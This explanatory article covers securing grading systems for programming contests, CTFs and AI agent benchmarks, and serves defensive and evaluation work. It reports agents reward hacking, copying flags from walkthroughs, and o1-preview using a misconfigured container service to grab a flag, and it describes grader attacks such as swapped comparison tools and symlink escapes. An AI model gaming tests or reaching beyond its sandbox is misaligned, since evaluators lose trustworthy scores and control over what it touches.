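# Securing grading systems that run untrusted code from AI agents

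## What a grading system does and what untrusted code can do to it

A grading system is software that receives a program, tests it by running it, and records a score. Programming contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) have relied on these systems for decades. AI developers now use the same method to measure agents, which are AI models that work in steps with tools such as a command line, files and a browser. The system has to run code from a contestant or agent whose score depends on the result, and that code may do something other than solve the problem.

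### A submission in a programming contest

Suppose a task asks for the shortest route through a road network. A contestant writes a program and uploads its source code, called the submission, to a server. *Grading Systems for Algorithmic Contests* (Erdősné Németh and Zsakó, 2018) describes how the server then compiles the code, runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares each output with the correct one. In most cases the two must match exactly. For more complicated problems, such as when two routes may be equally short, the organisers supply a checking program that inspects the answer instead. The component that makes this comparison and issues the verdict is called the judge, and the expected answers and unreleased inputs are called the hidden data.

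Every run has time and memory limits because contests reward efficiency as well as correctness. "Accepted" means that the program gave the right output within those limits. The failure verdicts are wrong answer, compile error, runtime error, time limit exceeded, and memory limit exceeded. A few judges add "restricted function" for a program that tries to use something that could harm the system. ICPC-style contests give credit only for a perfect solution, and some add a penalty, such as 20 minutes, for each wrong submission. The IOI groups its tests and awards a group's points only if a program passes every test in that group.

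A sandbox limits what the program can see, use and reach while it runs. Sandboxes depend heavily on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests for files, memory and network access. A container is a sandbox whose programs share the host machine's kernel but see their own files, processes and network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that exploits a kernel flaw from inside a container may gain control of the host. In a virtual machine, the same kind of attack gives it control of the simulated computer, and it must still break the simulation software to reach the host.

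### A candidate in SWE-bench

Agent benchmarks work similarly, with an evaluation harness in place of the contest website. The harness is the software that gives an agent its tasks, runs it and has its work graded. The candidate is the set of files that the agent leaves for grading.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from real software repairs. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, users report bugs and request features in "issues". A developer who resolves an issue submits the changed code, often with new tests, in a "pull request". Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and turned at least one test from failing to passing. For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and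 must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove.

The 2023 paper sets out the grading step by step:

1. The harness resets the project to its state before the repair, then prepares the right software versions and installs the project.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request, which the model has not seen.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the harness tries to fix its formatting, and a second failure scores zero.
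4. It runs the tests and works out from the printed log which ones passed.
5. It checks the results against two lists. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the original repair and passed after it. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both times, and they show whether the patch broke something that used to work.

A task counts as solved only if all its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so often a single test checks whether the bug is fixed.

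One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue was that the heading "Other Parameters" was formatted incorrectly when a certain setting was on. The model under test found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the attempt received no credit.

The present harness does this work in containers. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a prediction contains only the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The harness keeps the patch, the script that ran the tests, the tests' output and a log of its own actions. It reports a task as "unresolved" when the tests ran but did not pass, and as an "error" when it could not produce a result, usually because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the run timed out. A score can also be wrong without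 an attack. The guide warns that if operators grade a new patch for the same task under an old run's name, the harness returns the old result without testing the new patch.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the benchmark's tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that models now routinely get very high scores on it, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors with more languages, better-checked tasks and longer jobs.

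Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a complete job, such as configuring a system or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The tests run in the same container the agent worked in. By September 2026, the top score on the version 2.1 leaderboard was 87.4%.

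DeepSWE consists of 113 long programming tasks in five languages, which the company Datacurve wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects, by Epoch AI's count. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page says the harness adds the hand-written tests only at grading time and withholds the reference solution from the agent.

### What there is to protect

A grading system has to ensure that the recorded score reflects what the program or agent achieved on the task. It also has to protect what is outside the sandbox: the host machine, other people's submissions and anything reachable over the network.

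Untrusted code can falsify its score without harming the machine that runs it. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) describes a contest system that ran each submission and then called a file-comparison tool to check the output. Instead of solving the problem, one attacker's program replaced the comparison tool with a substitute that reported a match and then removed itself. The system accepted the submission, returned to its original state and graded all later submissions normally. The attack worked because submissions had a permission that no honest solution needed, and the fix is to withhold it.

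Untrusted code can also do damage without raising its score. A program that deletes every file it can reach, or fills the disk with output, earns no points, but it may stop grading for everyone else even if the judge records its failure correctly. The damage can be unintentional. The IOI introduced a limit on compilation time after a contestant submitted a legitimate program that took about 90 seconds to compile. Agents can also damage systems outside the grading system. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

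Protecting the host and protecting the score call for partly different defences. A stronger sandbox makes the host safer, but it does little to protect the score if the judge still relies on evidence from inside the sandbox.

### What untrusted code can do

Forišek's survey covers ten kinds of attack, sorted by when they happen. During compilation, a short program can keep the compiler running for an unreasonable time, exhaust the memory or include restricted files. During execution, a program can alter the test environment (where the code runs for grading), evade measurement of its running time or exploit a bug in the operating system. Over the whole contest, a contestant can intercept other people's submissions on the network, jam the printing service or use the verdicts as a covert channel (an unintended route for information) to learn about the hidden data. Forišek knew of practical attempts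 at many of these attacks and tried almost all of them on test installations of several contest systems.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the documented attacks on agent benchmarks into six classes. An agent may obtain hidden data, forge the test report, or tamper with the tests and the tools they use. Its code may let one test case influence another, or produce output that breaks the software reading it. The agent may also misuse its network access. Most of these attacks would have been familiar to a contest organiser in 2006. The substituted comparison tool was an example of tampering with grading tools. Forišek also mentions programs that let one test case influence another by saving results in a temporary file to speed up their next run.

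Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task that the score should measure. For example, an agent asked to add a feature to a small programming language can find the expected test results and hard-code them instead of building the feature. Reward hacking overlaps with breaking a grading system's security, but it doesn't require a breach. When tests are too weak, an agent can pass them without solving the task or reading or changing anything it shouldn't.

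### How an agent differs from a contestant

A contestant hands in one program, and the grading system decides where to put it, how to compile it and what it may access. An agent works inside a real or virtual computer, called its work environment, and by the end it may have edited source files, installed software and left programs running. When Houlamy and colleagues copied agents' files from one grading system to another, they had to leave out five tasks. The original tests for those tasks checked for a running server, software outside the task's own directories, or file permissions, which copying the files did not preserve. A SWE-bench patch contains less than a whole environment, but it can also add files to the project in which the tests will run.

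Agents can also have much more time than contestants. Contestants have a few hours for several problems, while a September 2026 benchmark described on Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page allows an agent up to 20 hours for each task. An agent can still influence the system after it stops working, because its code runs again during grading.

A rare trick is more likely to appear when agents make many attempts. Contests usually limit the number of submissions and penalize careless ones. SWE-bench's score is just the percentage of tasks solved, and benchmark operators routinely repeat runs to get steadier averages. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* dataset holds 36,289 graded responses from 68 test subjects to the 113 tasks, or about 320 per task. A trick that occurred in one attempt out of a thousand would appear about 36 times in a dataset that size.

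An agent may also know how the grading works. SWE-bench's harness and tasks are public, and such material can enter a model's training data or appear on a website that the agent may visit. Houlamy and colleagues therefore design for an agent that knows everything about the grading except the hidden data and any randomness used to generate test inputs. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so a designer who adopts it does not have to determine how much a particular model remembers about a particular benchmark.

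### What contest organisers assumed

Fifteen years after Forišek, Mareš (2021), in *Security of Grading Systems*, brought the survey up to date from experience on the IOI's technical committee. Neither author wrote down a formal model of the attacker. Their advice and the practices they describe nevertheless rest on assumptions about who is on the other side:

1. The submission is the source code of a single program, which the grading system compiles and runs.
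2. A correct program needs very little beyond reading an input and writing an output. Forišek could therefore advise organisers to forbid almost everything else, including the creation of further processes. By 2021 this had begun to give way, because some programming languages need several threads (parallel strands of execution) to run at all.
3. The contestant is short of time. Mareš considers some attacks hard to prepare under contest pressure, though he built an elaborate one himself and thought a contestant could write it in the few hours available.
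4. Submissions are few. Feedback on each one can reveal a little about the hidden data, and the limit on their number keeps a contestant from extracting all of it.
5. The contestant wants to win and gains nothing by stopping the system. Mareš reports that at on-site contests such stoppages are rare and usually accidental. They are more frequent in contests held over the internet.
6. Attacks on the machine itself use flaws that are already public. Forišek pictures a contestant who scans the grading machine for known vulnerabilities. Mareš tells developers not to worry about Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws published in 2018 that can expose data across security barriers, because the fixes in the Linux kernel suffice for properly sandboxed code.
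7. The contestant does not know the inside of the grading system. Past IOIs gave internal parts of their graders names that were hard to guess and disguised some of the data, and some contestants cheated successfully all the same.

Forišek rejects the last assumption and wants the design of a contest system to be public. Mareš also rejects it and calls for protection that does not depend on obscurity.

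Mareš mainly recommends keeping the trusted parts of a grading system apart from everything that handles the contestant's code, including the compiler, and connecting them through a narrow, well-defined interface. Houlamy and colleagues build on this advice but point out that it assumes the candidate is a single program. With an agent, the designer must first decide which changes to the work environment count as the candidate and which to leave behind.

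## How programming contests sandbox submitted programs

A program that only computes in its own memory can do little harm. To affect anything else on the machine, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Early contest sandboxes controlled which system calls a program could make, while most current ones limit what those calls can reach.

### Stopping the program at every call

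The first generation of Linux contest sandboxes used ptrace, a kernel feature intended for debuggers. A monitoring program asks the kernel to pause the submission whenever it is about to make a system call. The monitor inspects the call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open, and either lets the call proceed or kills the submission. This was by far the most common design when *A New Contest Sandbox* (Mareš and Blackham, 2012) reviewed the field.

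The monitor needs a long list of safe system calls. Mareš explains in his 2021 survey that even very simple library functions make a surprising variety of calls internally. Each addition makes it harder to argue that everything on the list is safe in all circumstances. The list also depends on the type of processor.

A program with two threads can get around the check. When a thread opens a file, it gives the kernel the address in memory where the file's name is stored. The monitor pauses the thread, reads the name, finds it harmless and lets the call continue. Before the kernel reads the name from memory itself, a second thread that shares the memory can change it, and the kernel then opens a file that the monitor never approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Mareš considers it almost impossible to avoid in a sandbox of this kind, which is therefore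 suitable only for single-threaded programs. This is a problem for Java and C#, whose runtimes start several threads of their own.

Tracing also slows programs down. Mareš and Blackham timed a program that made a million system calls. It took 3.56 seconds without a sandbox and 9.26 seconds under tracing. An ordinary task needs 10,000 calls at most, so the delay is negligible. In an interactive task, where the submission exchanges messages with another program, the number of calls can exceed a million and tracing can add more than five seconds.

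### Limiting what a call can reach

Mareš and Blackham wanted a sandbox that ran on standard Linux, worked with standard compilers and supported as many languages as practical. They ruled out virtual machines because the overhead at the time was high and too variable for fair timing. Instead they used namespaces, a kernel feature for dividing a large machine into several smaller ones. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource that all processes would normally share.

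Mareš and Blackham's design puts each submission into four new namespaces:

- The process namespace contains only the submission's own processes. The submission can't see any others, so it can't stop or disturb them. When the top process in the namespace exits, the kernel ends all the rest. Without this feature, it is almost impossible to reliably stop a malicious program that keeps starting new processes.
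- The network namespace has no network devices. A program may still create a socket, which is an endpoint for communication, but it has nothing outside to connect to.
- The filesystem namespace determines which directories exist for the program. Organisers can reduce these to a bare minimum. Older Unix systems had a similar tool, chroot, which changes the directory that a program treats as the top of the file system, but programs can escape from it more easily.
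- The inter-process communication namespace covers shared memory and message queues. Normally a process can create a shared block of memory that any other process on the machine may open, and traditional Unix had no way to put a barrier around such objects.

This design removes the race because no separate monitor reads the file name before the kernel does. A second thread can still change the name, but the program can only open files inside its namespace. In the same timing test, the program took 3.56 seconds in the new sandbox, the same as without a sandbox.

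Namespaces do not limit a program's resource use, so the design pairs them with control groups, which measure and cap it. Mareš and Blackham reviewed the Linux system calls for risks but could not prove that they had found them all. They noted that such a proof would require proving the whole Linux kernel correct.

### Filtering calls inside the kernel

Mareš and Blackham recognized that a future kernel might add a new kind of object that none of the namespaces their sandbox used would cover. They expected each new kind to come with its own namespace, which the sandbox could easily adopt.

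This has been only partly true. Isolate, the sandbox that grew out of their design, now blocks a few system calls because Linux does not properly separate the objects those calls use. These objects include a kernel store for cryptographic keys, a type of socket meant for virtual machines, and locks on files that several sandboxes can see. Two submissions could use them to communicate, in some cases even when one runs after the other has finished.

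The blocking relies on seccomp, which lets a process set a filter that the kernel runs every time the process makes a system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, many programs never use most of the calls available to them, and a filter reduces the amount of kernel code exposed to the program. A flaw in the code behind a blocked call is then much harder for the program to reach.

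A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow a memory address to read a file name. Mareš notes that this avoids the race that defeated the tracing sandboxes. It also means that the filter can't allow one file and forbid another, so that has to be done with the filesystem namespace. According to UT Austin's course slides *Sandbox mechanics*, namespaces limit what is visible to a job, control groups limit what it can consume, and seccomp limits which system calls it can make.

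Submitty, a grading system for university courses, makes heavier use of filters. According to its *documentation of system call filtering* (2025), the developers sorted all Linux system calls into categories by purpose. Instructors can allow extra categories for a whole assignment or a single test. To find out which categories an assignment needs, instructors record the system calls of a working program and run the recording through a tool. If a submission makes a forbidden call, the system terminates it and normally shows the student an error message, but seccomp does not report which call was forbidden. The categories need regular maintenance because new kernels add calls and new versions of common libraries use different ones.

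### A run in Isolate

Isolate began as part of an older contest system and is now a separate project that Mareš maintains. Its best-known user is the Contest Management System (CMS), the grading system named in IOI 2025's *Grading Environment*. A run has five steps:

1. Initialise. The grading system asks for a sandbox with a given number. Isolate creates a working directory and prints its location. If that sandbox already exists, Isolate resets it.
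2. Populate. The grading system copies the compiled program and its input files into the directory.
3. Run. Isolate starts the program in its namespaces, under an unprivileged user account that belongs to this sandbox number, and enforces the limits that the grading system has chosen.
4. Read the status file. Isolate records the running time, the memory used and the way the program ended.
5. Clean up. The grading system collects the output, and Isolate then deletes the temporary files.

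The status file has codes for a program that exited with an error, was terminated by a signal from the operating system, or ran out of time. A fourth code indicates an internal sandbox error, so the grading system can avoid counting a sandbox failure against the contestant. A normal exit produces no code. It shows only that the program finished, so the judge still has to check the answer.

By default, a submitted program may run only one process. It inherits almost none of the settings and open files of the software that started it. It can write to its working directory, a temporary directory and a temporary area for shared memory. It can read the standard system directories but not change them, and it can see only the processes running under its own user account.

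According to Isolate's manual, a program in the sandbox can't communicate with the outside world, and its resource use is limited. Much of this depends on the administrator, who has to provide a suitable kernel, set up control groups, assign separate numbers to sandboxes that run in parallel and enable disk quotas. Some options share the host's network, expose more directories or drop the system-call restrictions, and each weakens the default protections. Isolate starts with full administrator rights to set up the namespaces, then switches to the unprivileged account. The manual recommends against running Isolate inside a container, since container software usually doesn't hand over control groups properly and the sandbox would probably need extra privileges.

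The defaults are also more permissive than some organisers may want. Mareš and Blackham saw no way to forbid a submission from starting other programs, such as a ready-made calculator for very large numbers, so their solution was to keep those programs out of the visible directories. Isolate's default directories include those where Linux keeps its standard programs, so organisers who want to prevent this have to replace the default list with their own.

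### Other judges and student graders

DOMjudge, a grading system common at ICPC contests, combines a restricted directory tree, an unprivileged account and control groups. The PEG Judge, a public practice site, has relied on rules for individual system calls, which WCIPEG's *Judge:System calls* describes one by one. For example, a submission may request memory up to its limit, but it may not start another program. If it tries to, the judge kills it or the call fails.

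University courses need different languages and packages, which can conflict when they are all installed on one machine. Contests mostly avoid this problem. Peveler, Maicus and Cutler, whose 2019 proposal Mareš mentions, addressed it with containers. They built two versions of a student grader. One ran submissions in a jailed sandbox, which confines them to certain directories of the host, and the other ran them in containers with their own software. After comparing running time and memory use, they concluded that containers add about as much overhead as a jailed sandbox while isolating programs much as a virtual machine does. However, containers isolate programs less well than virtual machines do, because programs in a container still use the host's kernel.

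Gradescope, a commercial grading service, works similarly. According to its *Technical Details*, the system builds an image (a template for containers) once, when the instructor sets up the assignment, and then runs each submission in a new container made from that image. Instructors can install whatever they need in the image, and changes that a submission makes inside its container don't carry over to the next submission.

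Containers alone do not make a grading system secure. *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems* (Gast et al., 2025) examined 11 systems in use at a university, including some for security courses, and found at least one vulnerability in each. Most of the systems ran student code in containers, and many of the vulnerabilities came from how staff had configured the containers or what they had put inside them.

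### Why the compiler needs a sandbox too

Contests need to sandbox the compiler as well as the finished program, because the attacks on compilers in Forišek's survey are still possible. IOI 2025's organisers warned contestants that recent versions of GCC may use excessive resources when compiling certain code, such as a dynamic list with a very large fixed size.

A compiler can also leak files, because some compilers can copy a file's raw contents into the finished program. The program can then read that copy inside its sandbox, even if the original is not visible there. Mareš concludes that anything the compiler can read is effectively available to the solution. Compilers need many unexpected files, so administrators are tempted to let them read large parts of the disk. It is safer to compile in a sandbox that contains the compiler, its libraries and the submission, but no hidden data.

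Larger projects come with a build script, a file of commands that turns the source code into a working program. A grading system that uses the student's copy of this script runs the student's commands. An attacker could inject commands into the build this way on at least five of the 11 systems that Gast and colleagues studied. A grading system can prevent this by replacing the script with a trusted copy or checking that nobody has changed it.

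One of those systems, for a course on low-level programming, built student code in a restricted directory tree, but the tests were in the same tree. A submission could therefore copy them into the build log, which the student could read. The system also ran every student's build under the same user account, which let one student's code interfere with another's. Some of the software in the tree had not been updated for more than three years and had a published flaw that could let code escape. Isolate's separate accounts address the interference between students, but neither Isolate nor any other sandbox can hide tests or other files that an administrator has put inside it.

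### The Judge0 flaws

Even when a sandbox works as designed, the software around it can undo the protection. Judge0 is an open-source service that runs submitted code. In March 2024, Daniel Cooper reported three flaws in it, according to The Hacker News' *Sandbox Escape Vulnerabilities* (2024). Two received the maximum severity score of 10, and the third scored about 9.

The most basic flaw involved a symbolic link, a file that redirects any program that opens it to another location. Before running a submission, Judge0 wrote a script into the sandbox directory from outside the sandbox, using its own permissions. It did not account for links that untrusted code had placed there. OSV's *CVE-2024-28185* (2024) explains that such a link could redirect the write to a file elsewhere on the server. An attacker could then overwrite the server's own scripts and run code outside the sandbox.

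Judge0's developers patched this, but the service also changed the ownership of an untrusted file in the sandbox, again without allowing for the possibility that it was a link. According to *CVE-2024-28189* (2024), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, this flaw had no serious effect on its own but let attackers bypass the earlier patch. Version 1.13.1 fixed it.

The remaining flaw was in Judge0's default configuration. It let a user with sufficient access to the API make the server send network requests, and through them run code outside the sandbox with full administrator rights. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29021* (2024) lists the same version as the fix.

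Both link flaws came from trusting a path that untrusted code could change. A service can avoid them by keeping its own files where the submission can't write, and by never following links when it handles anything inside the sandbox, even to read results or delete old files. Isolate, for example, deletes symbolic links and anything else the program created that isn't a regular file or directory, by default. Its manual also recommends a kernel setting that restricts hard links (additional names for an existing file), because without it the user who runs the sandbox could trick Isolate into changing the owner of unrelated files.

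A grading system for agents faces the same danger whenever it copies a submission out of the agent's work environment, because the agent may have had hours to arrange the files there.

### From one program to a whole computer

Some of these practices transfer directly to agents. An operator can still deny all access by default and grant it item by item. UT Austin's slides treat every shared directory and socket as a permission that someone should review. For example, they recommend a read-only copy of the source and a separate build area, because a job that can write to the project it is being tested on can rewrite the evidence. Starting every run in a new sandbox is just as useful for agents, because it keeps one attempt's leftovers out of the next, and so is exposing as few files as possible, especially when some data must stay hidden.

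The restrictions on the program itself are much harder to keep for AI agents. Isolate allows one process by default and no outside network, and contest organisers may hide every other program. An agent that repairs a real project needs a command line, compilers, test tools and often a package manager to install software. Installing packages in advance, as Gradescope does, helps when the operator knows what the task requires. Recording a working program's system calls, as Submitty does, depends on the same knowledge. An agent may solve a task with tools that nobody anticipated, and a filter based on one reference solution could then block an honest attempt.

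Closing the sandbox ends every process in it, which is useful in a contest but causes problems for services. If the task is to set up a web server, the running server is part of the result, and closing the sandbox stops it before anyone can test it. The operator therefore has to test the server inside the original sandbox or have it started again in a new environment.

Some tasks, such as installing system packages or changing the machine's configuration, also require administrator rights. Three of the 11 university systems gave student code these rights inside its container. Gast and colleagues point out that in one of them the code could read everything in the container regardless of file permissions. An operator who grants an agent the same rights can't rely on file permissions to hide answers or protect a grading script, so both have to stay outside the sandbox.

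## How capture-the-flag platforms host services that are meant to be broken into

Taking over the machine is cheating in a programming contest, but it is often the task in a capture-the-flag competition (CTF). The organisers set up a deliberately vulnerable service, such as a web application, and put a secret string called the flag where players should be able to reach it only by exploiting the flaw. A player who finds the flag submits it to a scoring server, which checks it and awards the points.

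*Ten Years of iCTF* distinguishes interactive contests, which centre on what teams do to each other, from challenge-based ones, where players pick problems of varying difficulty. AI evaluations have mostly adopted the challenge-based form. Some of its problems are easy to host because players download an encrypted message or a program and analyse it on their own computer. Services that let a successful player run code on the organiser's machine are hard to host. The organiser has to assume that somebody will take over the challenge, and must prevent that person from reaching the scoreboard, the other challenges and the other players' sessions.

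### A new environment for each connection

All players can connect to the same service, or each team can have its own copy. *Deploying challenges*, the rCTF contest platform's guide for organisers, recommends a shared service when solving the challenge changes nothing that other players use. If the solution lets players run code, the guide requires a sandbox around every connection. Without one, the first team to succeed could replace the vulnerable program, leave a back door or stop the service for everyone.

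NsJail is a common tool for hosting these services. It isolates programs much as Isolate does, but it can also wait for network connections and start a new sandbox for each one. Every player then attacks a private copy of the service.

kCTF is a hosting system built around nsjail. It uses Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines. Google's *kCTF in 8 minutes* describes the layers: the vulnerable program runs inside nsjail, nsjail runs inside a container, and the container runs on a virtual machine. Google's introduction says this makes it impossible for a player with code execution to affect other participants' environments. Google's *Security Threat Model* is more cautious and acknowledges that a flaw in the Linux kernel or in Kubernetes could let a player compromise the system from inside a challenge.

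To set up this isolation, the challenge author has to list every file the challenge needs, and some challenges need changes before they will run under kCTF's restrictions. Challenges that store data between connections are harder to isolate, because a player may leave traces in the shared storage that help the next player solve the challenge faster. rCTF recommends a separate copy of these challenges for each team, so the organiser has to pay for many copies of the same service.

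### Keeping the platform away from the challenges

rCTF tells organisers not to put vulnerable challenges on the server that holds the contest database or participants' data. Giving each challenge its own virtual machine costs more, but a compromised challenge is then less likely to harm the rest of the event by filling the disk, escaping its container or crashing the host. On cloud machines, organisers should also block the metadata service, an internal address that can expose credentials for the cloud account.

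A programming contest can keep its expected answers outside the sandbox, but a flag usually has to be inside the challenge, because a player who succeeds must be able to read it. kCTF stores flags and the organisers' own exploits in the challenges' container images, so an attacker who broke into the image storage could get the answers to every challenge without solving any.

### A different flag for each team

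If every team has the same flag, one team can give it to another. In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues describe how they dealt with this in PicoCTF 2014, a 12-day contest for school students with 3,185 eligible teams. For some problems, they generated a pool of instances in advance, each with its own flag, and assigned one to each team. If a team submitted the flag for a different instance, the server recorded it as a sign of possible sharing.

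About 0.8% of the flags submitted to these problems were copied, and about 14% of teams submitted at least one copied flag. In 68% of cases, the team later solved the problem itself. When a flag appeared on a public message board or video stream, the organisers could usually tell which team it came from and ask for its removal.

Generating many versions of a problem made testing harder. In one challenge the server encrypted a message with a random key, but in one of the 100 instances the key was zero, which left the message unencrypted. In another, a bug in the checking program cut off flags that ended in certain letters. The bug affected about one instance in 13, and the organisers missed it despite solving several instances by hand before the contest. They had tried creating instances on demand, but the server could not keep up, so they switched to a fixed pool in which two teams occasionally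 get the same flag.

Giving each team a different flag does not stop one team from explaining its method to another. Similarly, generating a new flag for each run makes old flags useless to an agent that finds them online or remembers them from training, but the agent can still learn how to solve the challenge from a published walkthrough.

### Overload and broken challenges

A player can disrupt a contest by opening too many connections. To limit this, kCTF can require a proof of work, a small computation that the player's computer must complete before it may connect. Google's *kCTF Infrastructure Walkthrough* suggests setting it to take at least 10 seconds in a real contest. At that setting, a thousand connections take nearly three hours of computing on one machine. Honest players have to wait as well, so the feature is off by default, and organisers can turn it on if abuse begins. Proof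 of work does not stop a player from connecting once and then using the server to mine cryptocurrency, so Google recommends stricter resource limits in nsjail for that problem.

A challenge can also break without anyone attacking it. kCTF lets the author supply a health check, a separate container that regularly tests the challenge and can run the known exploit against it. If the exploit fails, Kubernetes stops sending players to that copy and restarts it. Google warns that without a health check, organisers may learn from players that a challenge is down and not know how long it has been broken. The health check needs a working solution, which the organisers have to write, maintain and keep secret. Players may also mistake automatic restarts for a network fault.

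### Rules about what players may attack

Contest rules also forbid attacks on the platform itself. US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* prohibits attacks on the scoreboard and other core infrastructure, and disqualifies players who flood or crash services. At a contest run by Cal Poly (2025), the penalty for manipulating the scoring system, or trying to, was immediate disqualification from that event and all future ones.

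Some contests also require players to explain how they got their flags. In MITRE's eCTF, student teams attack each other's designs for a secure device. MITRE's *Rules* require teams to submit a short description of the attack for every flag they capture, with enough detail for the defending team to fix the flaw. The organisers may remove points for flags submitted without a description. The organisers of NuttyShell's 2026 contest checked the top five teams' write-ups before announcing the winners.

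Rules are easy to write, and they cover things that a sandbox can't prevent, such as sharing flags, but they depend on people having something to lose. According to Google's threat model, attackers mostly gain reputation from breaking kCTF, and a fair, well-run contest gives skilled players less reason to attack it. Even so, the copied flags in PicoCTF show that many teams will break a rule at least once.

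### How AI evaluations use the format

CTF challenges suit AI evaluations because there are many ways to break into a system but only one flag to check. *Cybench* (2024) took 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and gave agents a command line to solve them with. Cybench's grader compares the submitted flag with the correct one and awards 1 or 0, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

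*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) uses real software instead of contest puzzles. Its 898 tasks are built from known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn the flaw into an attack that runs code with permissions it should not have.

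The agent works in one container and attacks a target in another. It can connect to the target repeatedly and ask a separate control server to reset it to a clean state. The system generates a new flag and stores it where the agent has no legitimate way to read it. For V8, Wang and colleagues also removed convenience functions that let scripts read files directly, because an agent could have used them to get the flag without exploiting anything.

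In the kernel tasks, unlike in kCTF, nsjail is part of the challenge. Each connection gets its own virtual machine, and the agent's code runs in an nsjail sandbox inside it. The flag is on a storage device that the code can read only if it breaks out of the sandbox through the kernel. The virtual machine has to protect the host even when the agent succeeds. Runs of ExploitGym led to a security incident in July 2026.

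DeepRed, described in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells* (2026), runs its challenges as full virtual machines. The model stays outside and controls a second virtual machine, which contains security tools and shares an isolated network with the challenge machine. If the agent is allowed to search the web, DeepRed removes known write-ups and direct references to the flag from the results. It also gives partial credit for intermediate milestones, which helps distinguish an agent that almost finished from one that never found the flaw.

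### Checking how an agent got the flag

A correct flag proves that the agent obtained the secret, but not how. Wang and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if the agent submits the flag and an AI judge, after reading the transcript and the agent's files, concludes that the agent exploited the intended vulnerability.

This made a large difference to the scores. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. In most of the other cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Sometimes it decided the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one.

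These agents had still broken into the target, so the extra flags are evidence that a model can break into a piece of software. They are misleading only if the evaluator wants to know whether it can exploit a particular flaw. Human CTF players also find unexpected solutions, and organisers normally accept them if the player stays within the rules.

Agents can also get a flag in ways that show much less skill. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that some agents on Cybench had looked up walkthroughs online and in some cases copied the flag from the page. In another case, the agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

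*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench, and used AI judges to reconstruct 1,435 attempts. Depending on the benchmark, the transcripts showed a working exploit behind only 62–87% of the flags. The rest were not all shortcuts in the usual sense. In 127 attempts the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and remembered nine from training.

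A simple filter can't replace this kind of review. Milner and colleagues tried classifying each flag by the command that first revealed it, but their filter marked 28% of the flags with a demonstrated exploit and 29% of those without one. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or just print a flag that someone left exposed, so a reviewer has to read the earlier steps to tell which happened.

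AI judges did much better on ExploitGym. Human experts labelled 58 successful attempts, and one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. On 313 scored tasks, the two judges agreed 94% of the time, and human reviewers settled the remaining cases. But Wang and colleagues used only the less accurate judge for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI found that its review tool was more reliable when the tool had the intended solution. Many ExploitGym tasks have no known exploit, so there isn't always a solution to give the judges.

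### The broken challenge of 2024

Without known exploits, those tasks also can't have a kCTF-style health check, and some may be impossible. When a task is impossible, agents sometimes look for another way to get the flag.

OpenAI (2024) describes an early example in its safety report on the o1 models. A version of o1-preview without the final safety training was attempting a CTF challenge, but a bug in the evaluation system had stopped the challenge's container from starting. While searching the network for the container, the model found that a configuration mistake let it reach the service that manages the host's containers. It briefly tried to repair the challenge, then used the service to get the flag, which a grader that only compared flags would have recorded as a success.

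OpenAI called the behaviour benign and in line with the troubleshooting it expects models to do. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. The wider evaluation system stayed secure because OpenAI had not relied on the container or the virtual machine to contain the model. Under ordinary CTF practice, a health check would have caught the broken challenge, and the management service would not have been reachable from the challenge network.

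OpenAI did not see this kind of reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks when it tested the final o1 model later that year, but the problem has continued with newer models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

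### Why rules are a weaker safeguard for agents

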